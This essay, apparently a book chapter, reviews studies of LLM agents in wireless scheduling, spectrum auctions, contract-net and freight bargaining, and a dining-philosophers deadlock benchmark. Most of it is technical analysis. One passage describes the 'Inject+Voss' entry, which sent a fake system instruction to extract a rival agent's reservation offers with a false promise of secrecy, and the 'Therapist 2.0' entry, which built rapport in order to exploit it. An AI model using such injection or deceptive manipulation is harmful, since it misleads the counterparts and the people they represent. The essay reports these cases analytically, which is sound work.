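Fan and colleagues' access points exchange messages in every 400-microsecond round. If an agent took ten seconds to answer, that would be as long as 25,000 rounds, so a schedule that suits only the next round would be useless by the time the agents agreed on it. If the lead's agent and the neighbour's agent each took ten seconds to answer in every round, the 18 rounds in which they settled on a strategy would take six minutes.

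But two access points and their clients may stay in place for an hour. If the agents talked once per layout and agreed on a schedule they could keep using without new messages, talking would take up almost none of that time.

The better a fixed rule is, the longer a negotiated result has to last to beat it. Suppose a rule captures a share *r* of the gain immediately, while negotiating parties keep their old schedule until they agree. The talks then beat the rule only if *V* is greater than *d*/(1 − *r*). The result of ten-second talks has to last more than 50 seconds to beat a rule that captures 80% of the gain, and more than 200 seconds to beat one that captures 95%. The parties can also follow the rule while they talk, but then the talks can add only the remaining 20% or 5%.

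Designers can get around the limit by using a faster model. They can also give the model decisions that stay valid for longer, and leave the urgent ones to ordinary code.

### A model that sets the policy for a fast scheduler

Control systems often divide work between loops that run at different speeds. A fast loop decides which device transmits next, and a slower one adjusts the fast loop's settings. A ten-second delay ruins a slot assignment but matters little for a setting such as "save power on this channel", which can stay valid for minutes.

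Wang and colleagues' controller for the 6 GHz band, which Wi-Fi shares with 5G, divides the work in this way, although its model still answers in every scheduling period of 0.1 seconds. The model reads a summary of how busy each channel is and of each device's reception, queue, battery, deadline and priority. It then chooses

- a fairness index α of 0, 1 or 2;
- the largest share of each channel's time that Wi-Fi and 5G may each use;
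- a weight for each of four classes of traffic, from emergency to bulk.

Code does the rest. It assigns each device to a channel, gives urgent traffic the minimum it needs and divides the remaining time. For devices with equal weights and batteries, the share of the remainder is proportional to

1 / (data already received in this period)^α

Suppose a phone has already received 4 megabits and a laptop 1 megabit. With α = 0, they split the remaining time equally. With α = 1, the laptop gets four times as much time as the phone, and with α = 2, sixteen times as much.

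The code also restricts what the model can do. It accepts only the three values of α, keeps the weights between 0.1 and 10, and lowers the time limits on busy channels. For example, if a channel is busy 40% of the time, its time limit is at most 80%. If the model's answer doesn't arrive or has the wrong format, a hand-written rule sets the policy instead.

The same rule was the baseline. In simulations with 28 devices on two channels, the controller used 35.3% less energy with GPT-4o-mini than with the rule, but delivered somewhat less data. With GPT-5-mini, it delivered 3.5% more data than with the rule and 12.2% more data per joule, which implies that it used about 8% less energy.

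The rule was a weak baseline for energy use because it picked the α that gave the highest throughput in every period. According to Wang and colleagues, it tended to choose α = 0 and fill channels until collisions wasted power, while the models stayed closer to α = 1 and left more time free. A rule with the models' settings might have saved as much energy, but the study did not include one. The runs covered only ten simulated seconds with a single set of random numbers, so the 3.5% could be due to chance. The published results leave out how often devices met their deadlines, although the simulator recorded it.

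Wang and colleagues do not report how long the models took to answer. The controller calls the model ten times a second, so if an answer takes one second, the policy is always ten periods out of date. That may do little harm, since conditions in the simulation drifted only slightly between periods, but then the controller doesn't need to call the model so often.

### A node that adapts without talking

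A language model can also set the policy for a single device. In *CP-AgentNet*, Kwon and Zhang simulated a node that shares a channel with devices using other protocols. The node never exchanges messages with these devices, but it learns which of their packets arrive. Time is divided into frames of ten one-millisecond slots. Once a second, GPT-4o sets the node's probability of transmitting in each slot, and the node keeps to these probabilities until the next update.

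In one example, a neighbour always transmits in slots 3 and 5. An observer agent notices that these slots are always occupied and tells a second agent, which sets the transmission probability for them to 0. The second agent then tries several values for the other eight slots and settles on 0.375.

Both agents follow strategies that a third agent wrote beforehand. That agent studied four simulated demonstrations, tested its ideas and revised them when they fell short. Where a strategy needs a calculation, the model writes a Python function, which the system stores and reuses without calling the model again. *ComAgent* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole task this way. Its models search the literature, plan and write an optimization program, which ordinary computers then run.

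Kwon and Zhang measured a node's error as the gap between its throughput and that of an ideal node with full knowledge of its neighbours. In their main test, which lasted 100 simulated seconds, neighbours joined or left every 25 seconds. The language-model node's error was 0.0476, compared with 0.227 for a node that used reinforcement learning. When the neighbours stayed the same, the language-model node's lead was usually smaller, and it did worse in one case, where its only neighbour transmitted in fixed slots and the best plan was to use the other eight. Its error there was 0.19, compared with 0.14 for the reinforcement-learning node.

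The strategies written in advance reduced the error most. In the changing test, GPT-4o had an error of 0.154 without any of the supporting agents, 0.153 with only the observer, and 0.089 with only the strategies.

A few lines of code might do as well in this test. The node's goal was to maximize the sum of the logarithms of everyone's throughput, which heavily penalises starving any device. Suppose *n* neighbours each transmit at random with a fixed probability, and the node transmits with probability *p*. Its own throughput is proportional to *p*, and each neighbour's is proportional to 1 − *p*, so the node has to maximize

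log *p* + *n* log(1 − *p*)

The maximum is at *p* = 1/(*n* + 1), so the node should transmit in a third of the slots with two such neighbours and in a quarter with three. Because the node receives separate results for each neighbour, a program could count the neighbours, apply the formula and avoid any slot that is always occupied. Kwon and Zhang did not test such a program. The formula does not hold when neighbours listen before transmitting or back off after collisions. In four tests with neighbours of this kind, the language-model node beat the reinforcement-learning node by 14 to 29% on the same fairness score.

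Kwon and Zhang also used the method on a wired link, where senders must decide how much data to have in transit at once. Two common sets of rules, CUBIC and BBR, share such a link badly. CUBIC took 575 kb/s and BBR took 211 kb/s, which scores 0.823 on Jain's fairness index, where 1 is a perfectly equal split. The language-model sender scored 0.997 alongside CUBIC and 0.984 alongside BBR. Cx-TCP, a method designed by hand, scored 0.976 and 0.999 in the same pairings, so the language model matched existing engineering but did not improve on it.

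Kwon and Zhang argue that the node has to update its settings faster than the set of active users changes. They say these changes come several seconds apart, so they chose one-second updates. GPT-4o took 19.1 seconds to make the decisions for ten simulated seconds, or about 1.9 seconds per update. GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, took 10.1 seconds with almost the same error. If the set of users changes every five seconds, these delays limit the node to about 62% of the possible gain with GPT-4o and 80% with GPT-4.1-nano. The simulation did not account for the delays, and Kwon and Zhang say the system is not yet ready for real-time use.

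### Base stations that read requests in text

In a mobile network, a base station can collect requests from all its devices and tell each one what to do. In *Resilient LLM-Empowered Semantic MAC Protocols via Zero-Shot Adaptation and Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), the devices make these requests in fixed sentences, such as "UE 1 has 2 packets in the buffer", where UE means a user's device. A language model at the base station answers with a number for each device's action, which is to wait, transmit, or delete a packet that has already arrived. If code can't find a device's number in the answer, that device stays silent.

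The devices report in a fixed sentence where only the packet count changes, and they don't bargain. Kim and colleagues use text because the number of devices can vary, and each added device adds one sentence to the language model's input. The alternative is a small neural network with a fixed number of inputs. When they added a third device to a neural network trained for two, throughput fell to 0.08 packets per slot, and retraining brought it to 0.51.

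Kim and colleagues therefore use the language model as a stopgap. It runs the channel right after a change and helps train the small network, which takes over once it performs better. They scored each method by how well it met a range of throughput targets during the 150 training episodes after the change. The combination scored 24% higher than slotted ALOHA, in which devices transmit at random, and 21% higher than retraining the small network alone. The handover also saves computing, because the language model has 10.7 billion parameters and the small network about 51,000. By the study's count, the language model needs about 65 million times as much computation.

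Slotted ALOHA is a poor baseline here because it doesn't use the devices' reports. The base station receives every queue length before each slot, so a rule that always gives the slot to the longest queue would prevent all collisions. Each of the three devices received a new packet in 30% of slots, an average of 0.9 packets per slot in total. The longest-queue rule could probably deliver most of them, well above the retrained network's 0.51 packets per slot, and it would work for any number of devices without a language model.

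Tan, Li and Zhao (2025) wanted a model fast enough to keep making the scheduling decisions itself. In *LLM4MAC*, they trained Flan-T5, a compact language model, by reinforcement learning on simulated networks of two to five devices. The devices have only two possible messages and the base station has three, and none of the messages has a meaning set in advance. The model learns during training which messages and actions lead to successful deliveries.

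The software reads the probability that the model assigns to each permitted action and uses those probabilities to choose one, rather than having the model write out an answer. This rules out invalid answers. Tan and colleagues report response times of microseconds, compared with seconds for a language model that composes a reply.

The trained model delivered more packets than a hand-designed protocol, two other learned methods and a version without messages. The version without messages did worst. A language model that learned from examples of the hand-designed protocol could not do much better than its examples. The trained model needed labels in its prompt identifying the device it was deciding for. Without them, throughput fell by 22.5% with two devices and by about half with five.

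A follow-up paper, *LLM-Empowered Agentic MAC Protocols* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the devices some freedom. The base station announces which blocks of frequency it has planned for each device. Each device then chooses its own blocks and is rewarded both for successful transmissions and for staying close to the plan. Throughput was up to 81.1% higher than with hand-written methods and up to 46.6% higher than with other learned methods.

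Tan and colleagues also tested a version without this freedom, in which devices simply obeyed. Letting devices choose made their use of the blocks about 25% more efficient and raised the overall score by about 18%. A device has more accurate information about its own reception than the base station, whose measurements may be out of date. It can therefore improve on a plan without a long exchange, much as the neighbours in Fan and colleagues' study respond to a proposed schedule.

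In the follow-up, models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 performed about equally well, and all did better than a similar network that had not been trained on text. So for a narrow scheduling task, designers may be able to cut the delay by using a small model without losing much performance.

### Language inside announce, bid and award

The contract net, a bargaining procedure for computer programs, dates from 1980. A program with a task announces it, others bid, and the announcer awards the task to the best bidder. The order of these steps is fixed, and the programs negotiate only who takes the task and on what terms.

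Lajili and Brahmi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing*, applied contract net negotiation to groups of servers that analyse live data near the people who use it. When one group has too much work, its agent looks for another group that can take a task. Their version allows up to three rounds of bidding. If the first bids are close or uncertain, the agent announcing the task gives the remaining candidates more information and asks them to revise their bids.

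In one example, an agent tries to move the analysis of a patient's heart signal. One server group makes the best first bid, but its forecast is uncertain. The announcing agent adds a warning about reliability, the candidates reconsider, and a different group gets the task. A standard contract net would have awarded the task after the first bids.

The agents write in ordinary language, but each message also has a label such as "propose" or "refuse". Code checks processor capacity, memory, bandwidth and deadlines, and ranks the valid bids, so an agent cannot use a persuasive message to win a task for servers that lack the capacity.

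Lajili and Brahmi simulated a sudden rise in work over 300 seconds, divided into 30 windows. Agents needed to move work in 23 of them:

| | One round, rules | Several rounds, rules | Several rounds, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines | 53% | 37% | 3% |
| Overall score | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.61 |
| Messages | 92 | 184 | 276 |
| Model time | none | none | 83.56 s |

These percentages correspond to about 16, 11 and 1 of the 30 windows. The fall from 16 to 11 comes from letting rule-based agents revise their bids. The fall from 11 to 1 is harder to interpret, because the language-model agents also received warnings and other descriptions that the rule-based agents did not. Lajili and Brahmi acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution. Giving the rule-based agents the same warnings, in coded fields, would help isolate it.

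In a second test, several agents looked for servers at the same time. With one round of bidding, they resolved none of the conflicts between their requests. With several rounds, in which code reserved capacity after each award, rule-based agents resolved 86% of conflicts in the largest test (20 agents and 12 requests), and language-model agents resolved 91%. The language-model agents' advantage in the overall score shrank from 22% with five agents to 4% with 20. Most of the improvement therefore came from reserving capacity and revising bids, which do not require natural language.

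The model took about 3.6 seconds each time an agent needed to move work. If each decision is valid for one ten-second window, that delay leaves at most 64% of the gain. Lajili and Brahmi recommend using rules for routine cases and calling the model only when bids conflict, forecasts are uncertain or a warning is not numerical. This would shorten most negotiations while still using the model for information that the rules can't process.

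### Auctions for radio spectrum

An auction fixes even more of the procedure than a contract net. In Abognah and Basir's *BLAST* (2026), LLM agents trade the right to use a 10 MHz block of spectrum in a given area for a given time. They decide whether to buy or sell and at what price, but don't talk to each other. A smart contract, a program that runs on a ledger shared by all the traders, picks the winner and sets the payment. The agents submit scrambled bids and reveal them after bidding closes, so none can adjust its bid to a rival's.

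In each agent, one part reads past sales, a second then plans a bid, and a third then checks that the agent has enough money or owns the block it wants to sell. Abognah and Basir tested the agents under three sale rules: a posted price, a first-price auction in which the winner pays its own bid, and a second-price auction in which the winner pays the highest losing bid.

The sale rule determines how much strategy a bidder needs. Suppose a block is worth $200 to a buyer. In a first-price auction, bidding $200 leaves no profit, so the buyer has to guess how far below $200 to bid. With three buyers whose valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, the standard answer is two thirds of the value, or about $133.

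In a second-price auction, a buyer who values a block of spectrum at $200 should bid $200. If the best rival bids $150, the buyer wins and gains $50, which a bid of $140 would have lost. If the best rival bids $220, outbidding it would cost the buyer $20 more than the block is worth. One line of code can follow this strategy, so a language model can add little to the bidding, but it could still help estimate what the spectrum is worth.

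One seller offered 25 blocks to three buyers, with Gemini 2.5 Flash running the agents. The table gives the total benefit to buyers and sellers:

| Sale rule | Buyers value spectrum differently | All buyers value it equally |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price | $2,775 | $4,050 |
| First-price auction | $2,600 | $3,525 |
| Second-price auction | $3,050 | $4,050 |

When buyers valued the blocks differently, the second-price auction did best because it more often gave blocks to the buyers who valued them most. It also concentrated ownership more than the other rules did. When buyers valued the blocks equally, the total did not depend on which buyer won, so the first-price auction's shortfall of $525 must have come from which trades the agents made.

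Abognah and Basir recommend the second-price auction and report that it captured up to 71% of the theoretical benefit. That figure comes from the test with equal valuations, in which the other two rules reached 75%. The theoretical benefit also varied between sale rules even though the blocks and valuations were the same, so comparing the dollar totals is safer.

They also found that the LLM agents produced more competition, less concentrated ownership and a larger total benefit than agents that followed preset formulas. In the second-price auction, if the formula-based agents did not bid their true valuations, a better formula might have closed the gap.

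Delay is a smaller problem in a market like this if the rights last long enough. Ten seconds of deliberation would use up less than 0.3% of a one-hour right, but a sixth of a one-minute right.

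## Bargaining with and without words, and against hand-written negotiators

Radio studies rarely separate the effect of language from the effect of exchanging information at all. When Fan and colleagues stopped their access points from exchanging messages, the agents lost both the sentences and the schedules those sentences contained. Two studies of trade come closer to separating these effects. One compared the same agents exchanging sentences and exchanging only numbers, and the other compared language models with negotiators written in ordinary code.

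These studies concern supply contracts and freight prices, not radio channels. Dividing a profit is like dividing time slots in that a larger share for one side leaves less for the other. But a party in either study cannot take more than its deal allows, whereas an access point can still transmit in a slot it has given up.

### A contract with two numbers

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models bargain as buyer and seller over how many units to supply and the total payment. The seller makes each unit for $30, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The two take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything if they fail to agree. Their profits are

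- buyer: 60 × expected sales − payment
- seller: payment − 30 × units ordered

Suppose demand is high and the buyer and seller agree on 80 units for $3,300. Demand fluctuates, so the buyer can expect to sell about 76 units, for $4,561. That leaves the buyer a profit of $1,261 and the seller $900. The quantity determines their total profit, which is at its maximum here, and the payment determines how they split it.

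Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each company. They ran 9,840 negotiations, including 2,160 in the main test, where each model bargained with a copy of itself. The prompts explained the profit formulas but not how to bargain.

In the calculated benchmark, two perfectly rational players settle in 1.25 rounds on average, while the language models took 2.98. Part of the delay came from sellers' opening offers. A rational seller opens with terms that only a high-demand buyer would accept, so the reply reveals the buyer's demand. The models opened at about 60 units on average, which is too few for one kind of buyer and too many for the other.

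The experiment penalized delay by multiplying each party's payoff by a factor between 0.9 and 0.4 after every round. At 0.9, a deal in round 3 is worth 81% of the same deal in round 1. With this penalty, the models kept 66% of the possible profit, compared with 96% for the rational players. Without it, the models kept 95%. An exchange of messages takes seconds, so the penalty would be far too harsh for a contract that lasts months, but it may be realistic for a schedule that soon expires.

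### The same agents with numbers only

Liang and Xu then repeated the main test without free text. The agents could send only a quantity and a payment, or accept or reject an offer. In the original version they had sent formal offers too, with messages alongside, so the comparison measures what sentences add to a number. Efficiency here is the share of the largest possible total profit, without the penalty for delay, and failed talks count as zero:

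| Models | Agreement: words / numbers | Efficiency: words / numbers | Rounds: words / numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% / 100% | 98.9% / 98.3% | 3.25 / 3.23 |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% / 98.8% | 96.4% / 92.5% | 2.93 / 3.39 |
| Baseline | 96.8% / 90.6% | 91.0% / 87.7% | 2.75 / 2.81 |
| All | 98.9% / 96.4% | 95.4% / 92.8% | 2.98 / 3.15 |

The flagship models did almost as well without words. Among the others, most of the loss came from GPT-4o-mini, whose efficiency fell from 84.6% to 74.7%, and Qwen3-32B, whose efficiency fell from 96.1% to 85.7%. The other seven models lost less than half a percentage point on average.

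Words seem to have helped mainly by preventing failed talks. When talks succeeded, average efficiency was 96.5% with words and 96.3% without. Without words, though, the mid-tier models reached worse deals and the baseline models reached better ones.

In both versions, the agents were language models that could reason privately before each offer, so the test isolates the effect of the sentences they exchange.

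### Who gained from the words

Removing the messages changed the division of profit more than its size. GPT-5-mini's buyers received 41.9% of the profit with messages and 51.3% without, a difference of about $200 on the $2,161 contract above. For GPT-4o-mini, the buyer's share rose from 39.8 to 64.1%. It fell for Google's models, from 51.4 to 45.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 53.9 to 50.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The other five models showed no clear change. The average over all models rose only from 53.5 to 54.8% because these shifts partly cancel out.

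Liang and Xu conclude that the two OpenAI models were better sellers when they could use language. Each model played both buyer and seller, so the result could also mean that the models conceded more easily to written arguments when buying.

Differences between vendors were larger, and they largely remained when the models bargained without words. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers received on average 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, buyers received 91% both with and without words, so its tendency to sell cheaply must lie largely in the numbers it proposes and accepts.

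Liang and Xu also paired the flagships of different vendors. The table gives each model's average share of the profit against the other two:

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82 to 92% of the profit, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to add a margin to its costs and wait. If the models behaved the same way when negotiating over a radio channel, the choice of model could determine which of two neighbours got the larger share. Nobody has tested this, and vendors may change the models' behaviour with every new version.

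How fast payoffs shrank with delay had a stronger effect than either words or vendor. The prompt told each agent the rate for both sides. Buyers received 71% of the profit when their own payoffs shrank slowly and the seller's shrank quickly, and 40% when the rates were reversed. With rational players, buyers would have received about 91% and 13%, so the models split the profit more evenly.

### Deals that lose money

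In 19.2% of the baseline models' deals, the contract would lose money for one side, although the models were prompted to refuse such contracts. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%) made most of the bad deals. They were the only two models in the study that do not reason step by step before answering, but they were also older, so the cause is uncertain.

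In 79% of the loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Suppose demand is low and the seller offers 40 units for $2,300. A buyer that assumes it will sell all 40 at $60 each expects $2,400 in revenue and a $100 profit. But on average it will sell only about 36 units, for $2,161, and lose $139. A few lines of code could calculate the expected profit before the agent accepts, and Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models.

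A numeric field does not prevent every misunderstanding either. In four negotiations, GPT-4o-mini entered the unit price where the format required the total payment.

### Freight prices against rule-based and optimizing programs

Liang and Xu calculated how rational players would perform, but no conventional program bargained against their models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) ran that kind of comparison in a simulated freight market, where shippers hire carriers to truck their goods. Each shipper haggles with every carrier at the same time, with six turns per side. A matching procedure then pairs them, favouring low prices for shippers and high prices for carriers. A carrier that has agreed on a price can still lose the load to a cheaper rival.

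The nine language models competed with three programs on their own side of the market:

- R follows fixed rules. On a route with a reference price of $2,000, a carrier may ask for between $1,850 and $2,150. R opens at $2,105, and each concession after the first is half the size of the one before. The lowest price it will accept also falls over time. By the middle of the talks, it has dropped three quarters of the way to its floor.
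- OPT2 fits a straight line to the other side's past offers to predict how far that side will go. It then searches for the price with the best expected result, weighing a better price against the risk of refusal.
- ML2 learned to imitate OPT2's offers, and it uses a separate learned rule to decide when to accept.

The language models received the permitted price range and the history of offers, and replied with an action and a price. They exchanged no sentences, so the tournament tests their judgement as bargainers, not the value of dialogue. Each played 40 simulated days as a carrier and 40 as a shipper, which gives the following record:

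| Comparison | Model did worse | Model did better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With OPT2 and ML2 | 32 | 0 | 4 |
| With R, as carriers | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| With R, as shippers | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The four wins over R overstate how well the models bargained. As a carrier, R agreed to such low prices that it averaged $61 below the reference price. A carrier without a load scored zero, so a model could beat R by failing to make deals. This largely explains the wins of Llama 3.2 1B, which got a load on 38% of days, and DeepSeek-R1 70B, which got one on 3%. Only Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B beat R by closing better deals.

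Llama 3.3 70B was the strongest of the nine. As a shipper, it earned $1,264 a day, more than R ($1,163), OPT2 ($1,149) or ML2 ($1,118), but the differences could be due to chance. As a carrier, it averaged $25 above the reference price, compared with $64 for OPT2 and $69 for ML2.

### How far the freight result carries

Some of the defeats were mainly due to slow responses rather than poor bargaining. DeepSeek-R1 70B took about 92 seconds per call, just over the 90-second limit. The researchers ran it on one graphics card with too little memory to hold the whole model, so it might have finished in time on better hardware. Even Llama 3.3 70B needed about 30 seconds per call.

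Smaller models often broke the message format. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 7B lost a deal because its three attempts to accept an offer included a price, which the format did not allow in an acceptance. A person would easily have recognized the messages as acceptances.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have 1 to 72 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the best current ones. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues gave each model one fixed prompt and did not try to improve it. They also did not tune the programs' settings for each market, but the programs had been built for this kind of haggling. ML2 had learned from OPT2's practice talks with other programs, including three of the four it faced here.

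All four researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight negotiation, and they disclose this as a potential conflict of interest. They have published the code and results, so others can repeat the tournament with newer models.

Separate evidence also favours specialised programs. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents earned the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models earned about the same in total.

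But specialised programs can fail when the market changes. In the main part of the freight tournament, which had no language models, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues made shippers or carriers scarce. One carrier program, trained by reinforcement learning in one-to-one talks, got a load on 62% of days in a balanced market but on only 16% when shippers were scarce, because it had never learned to compete with other carriers. R got a load on at least 93% of days in every market, though at poor prices. When carriers were scarce, none of the nine shipper programs earned significantly more than any other.

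### Warm and ruthless negotiators

In the largest competition between negotiating agents, wording was closely linked to success. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 278 people to write prompts for agents and ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. A language model rated each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness).

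Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals. In the negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned slightly less than cold agents, while dominant agents earned more. The rental and job contracts covered several issues, so both parties could gain by trading concessions. Warm agents also created more joint value in these negotiations, but this advantage disappeared when failed talks were excluded.

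MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

In the transcripts, gratitude, positive language and questions were more common in negotiations that reached agreement, and long conversations were more common in those that failed. This does not prove that polite words caused the deals. Participants chose their own prompts, and a prompt that asks for empathy may also make an agent concede more, which would explain why warm agents earned less per deal. An agent is also more likely to say thank you after the other side has made a concession. The competition did not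 include a numbers-only version, which could have separated the effect of tone from that of concessions.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating anyway. The competition also had no repeated negotiations between agents that remember each other, whereas neighbouring access points would negotiate repeatedly.

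Free text also gave agents a way to attack each other. One entry, "Inject+Voss", sent a message disguised as a system instruction, asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promising that the answer would stay hidden. This trick made it one of the best agents at claiming value, although its counterparts rated it poorly. It could not have sent the request in a format that allowed only a price. The overall winner, "NegoMate", instead prepared carefully before each negotiation and kept its analysis from the other side. Agents that exchange only numbers can prepare in the same way.

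### Terms that do not fit in a number

Free text adds little for capable models when the parties already know what they are dividing and a number can express every possible offer. In Liang and Xu's test, it raised flagship models' efficiency by 0.6 percentage points. It helped some weaker models more, but replacing them with a stronger model would improve results further. The two slice agents that divide 60 MHz are in a similar position because each offer is an amount of bandwidth.

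Free text can still help with persuasion, especially of people. In ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* contest, planned for 2027, agents will exchange formal offers with a human opponent and argue for them in text. When two devices negotiate with each other, persuasion mostly benefits one owner at the other's expense.

A single number can't describe a deal that depends on events. Suppose two laboratories share a computing cluster, and one offers the other 60% of the machines overnight. The first laboratory may need them back within an hour if its own experiment crashes, except while the other is giving a live demonstration. Besides the 60% figure, a form would need separate fields for the crash, the deadline and the exception.

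Text is also useful when the parties have not settled what to bargain about. If a form asks only for a share of the machines, neither laboratory can use it to propose a later deadline in exchange for fewer machines. Either could suggest that trade in a sentence, and they could then record the agreed terms in fields that code can check. In both trade studies, the researchers fixed the issues in advance, so the results do not measure how much text helps agents discover new ones.

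## Agents that block each other when they reach for the same resource

The negotiators in the trade studies took turns, so each could respond to the other's last offer. Devices that share a resource often have to act at the same time, without seeing what the others are doing. If each device also keeps what it has already taken, the group can deadlock.

Suppose two programs on a shared computing cluster each need a graphics processor and a dataset that only one program can open at a time. One program takes the processor and waits for the dataset, while the other opens the dataset and waits for the processor. Neither will ever finish, although either could have finished alone. A collision between access points is milder, because each loses only a packet and can try again.

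### Five diners and five forks

The textbook model of deadlock is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra set as an exam question in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same time, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to put down the other.

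The classical solution is to number the forks from 1 to 5 and have every diner pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. A diner who holds one fork can then only be waiting for a higher-numbered one. The fork numbers therefore rise along any chain of waiting diners, so the chain can't loop back to its start.

"Pick up your left fork first" is also a fixed order, but it leads to deadlock because every diner starts with the fork on the same side. The numbered rule works because it makes one diner start with the fork on the other side.

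### Agents that reason alike

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) seated LLM agents at this table. In one transcript, three copies of GPT-5.2 each saw two free forks. Each agent sensibly decided to follow a consistent order, and each chose to start with its right fork. All three then held one fork each and were stuck.

The agents had the same model, the same instructions and the same view of the table, so they reasoned the same way and made the same move. An agent that tries to predict its neighbour's move has a related problem, because the neighbour is trying to predict its move too.

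Thinking alike helps when agents need to match each other. In a signalling game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), a light can stand for either a cat or a dog. Players score 10 points if they use the same convention, or 5 if they choose a safe move that needs no convention. Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean a cat, so it coordinated well with its own copies. But that choice was arbitrary, and pairs of different models scored well below 5 points.

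### How often the diners got stuck

In DPBench, a diner can pick up its left fork, pick up its right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. It sees only its own state and the two forks beside it. If two diners reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. A diner eats by holding both forks for one step, and then both forks go back on the table. A game lasts up to 30 steps. The instructions ask the agents to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible as a group and share them fairly, so their interests don't conflict.

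Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested five models and a player that chose its actions at random. The table shows games with five diners who acted simultaneously and could not talk:

| Player | Games | Deadlocks | 95% interval | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 13.3% | 5–30% | 0.303 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% | 0.437 |
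| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59–88% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% | 0.146 |

Random players rarely all make the same move, which protects them from deadlock. Four of the five models deadlocked more often than the random players, but there were too few games to tell whether GPT-5.2 did too. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok still ate faster than the random players while their games lasted.

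When the agents acted one at a time and saw each other's moves, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked, but Claude still deadlocked in 60% of games and Grok in 25%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari think Claude and Grok deadlocked because they tend to wait by default, and suspect that a prompt discouraging waiting would lead to fewer deadlocks.

The deadlock rates may make the models look worse than they are. A game ends as soon as every diner holds exactly one fork, so the agents have no chance to notice the deadlock and put a fork down. In a real system, one agent backing off would end the deadlock, although identical agents might all back off together and then all try again at the same time.

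Deadlock was less common with more diners. When the table grew from five diners to ten, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 76.7% to 16.7%. Deadlock requires every diner to hold one fork, so a single exception prevents it. If each diner independently has a 90% chance of making the common move, all five make it 59% of the time, but all ten only 35% of the time. Gemini's ten diners also ate 1.11 meals per step, nearly twice as many as ten random players. The extreme rates with five diners are therefore a poor guide to how agents would manage in a large group.

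### Messages, hints and a written rule

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, again with five diners acting simultaneously. Fairness is 1 when all diners eat equally often:

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 | 0.83 |
| One message round | 86.7% | 0.141 | 0.88 |
| Three message rounds | 0% | 0.557 | 0.69 |
| Five message rounds | 5% | 0.532 | 0.64 |
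| Hint to predict the neighbours | 5% | 0.585 | 0.62 |
| Hint to wait now and then | 0% | 0.275 | 0.51 |
| Written ordering rule | 0% | 0.733 | 0.41 |

Talking worked only in the versions with several rounds, which also changed the timing of the messages. With one round, a diner sends its message together with its move, so its neighbours read it a step too late. With three or five rounds, the diners exchange all their messages before anyone touches a fork. The benchmark has no version with a single round before the move, so it can't show whether the agents needed more discussion or just earlier messages. One announcement before the move might have been enough, as it can be for two access points dividing up slots.

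The written rule has even-numbered diners start with their right fork and odd-numbered diners with their left, which breaks the circle of waiting much as numbered forks do. The agents ate 32% more meals per step with this rule than with three rounds of talk. The rule also needs no extra model calls. For a full 30-step game, five diners need 150 calls without messages, 600 with three rounds of messages before each move, and 900 with five rounds.

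Agents did about as well with a hint as with conversation. The hint was to predict their neighbours' moves, choose an action that would work even if the neighbours reasoned similarly, and consider waiting if everyone was likely to reach at once. The difference between 0.585 and 0.557 meals per step is too small to matter, but the hint required no messages. The advice to wait occasionally resembles Wi-Fi's random back-off. It also prevented deadlock, but left agents idle for many steps.

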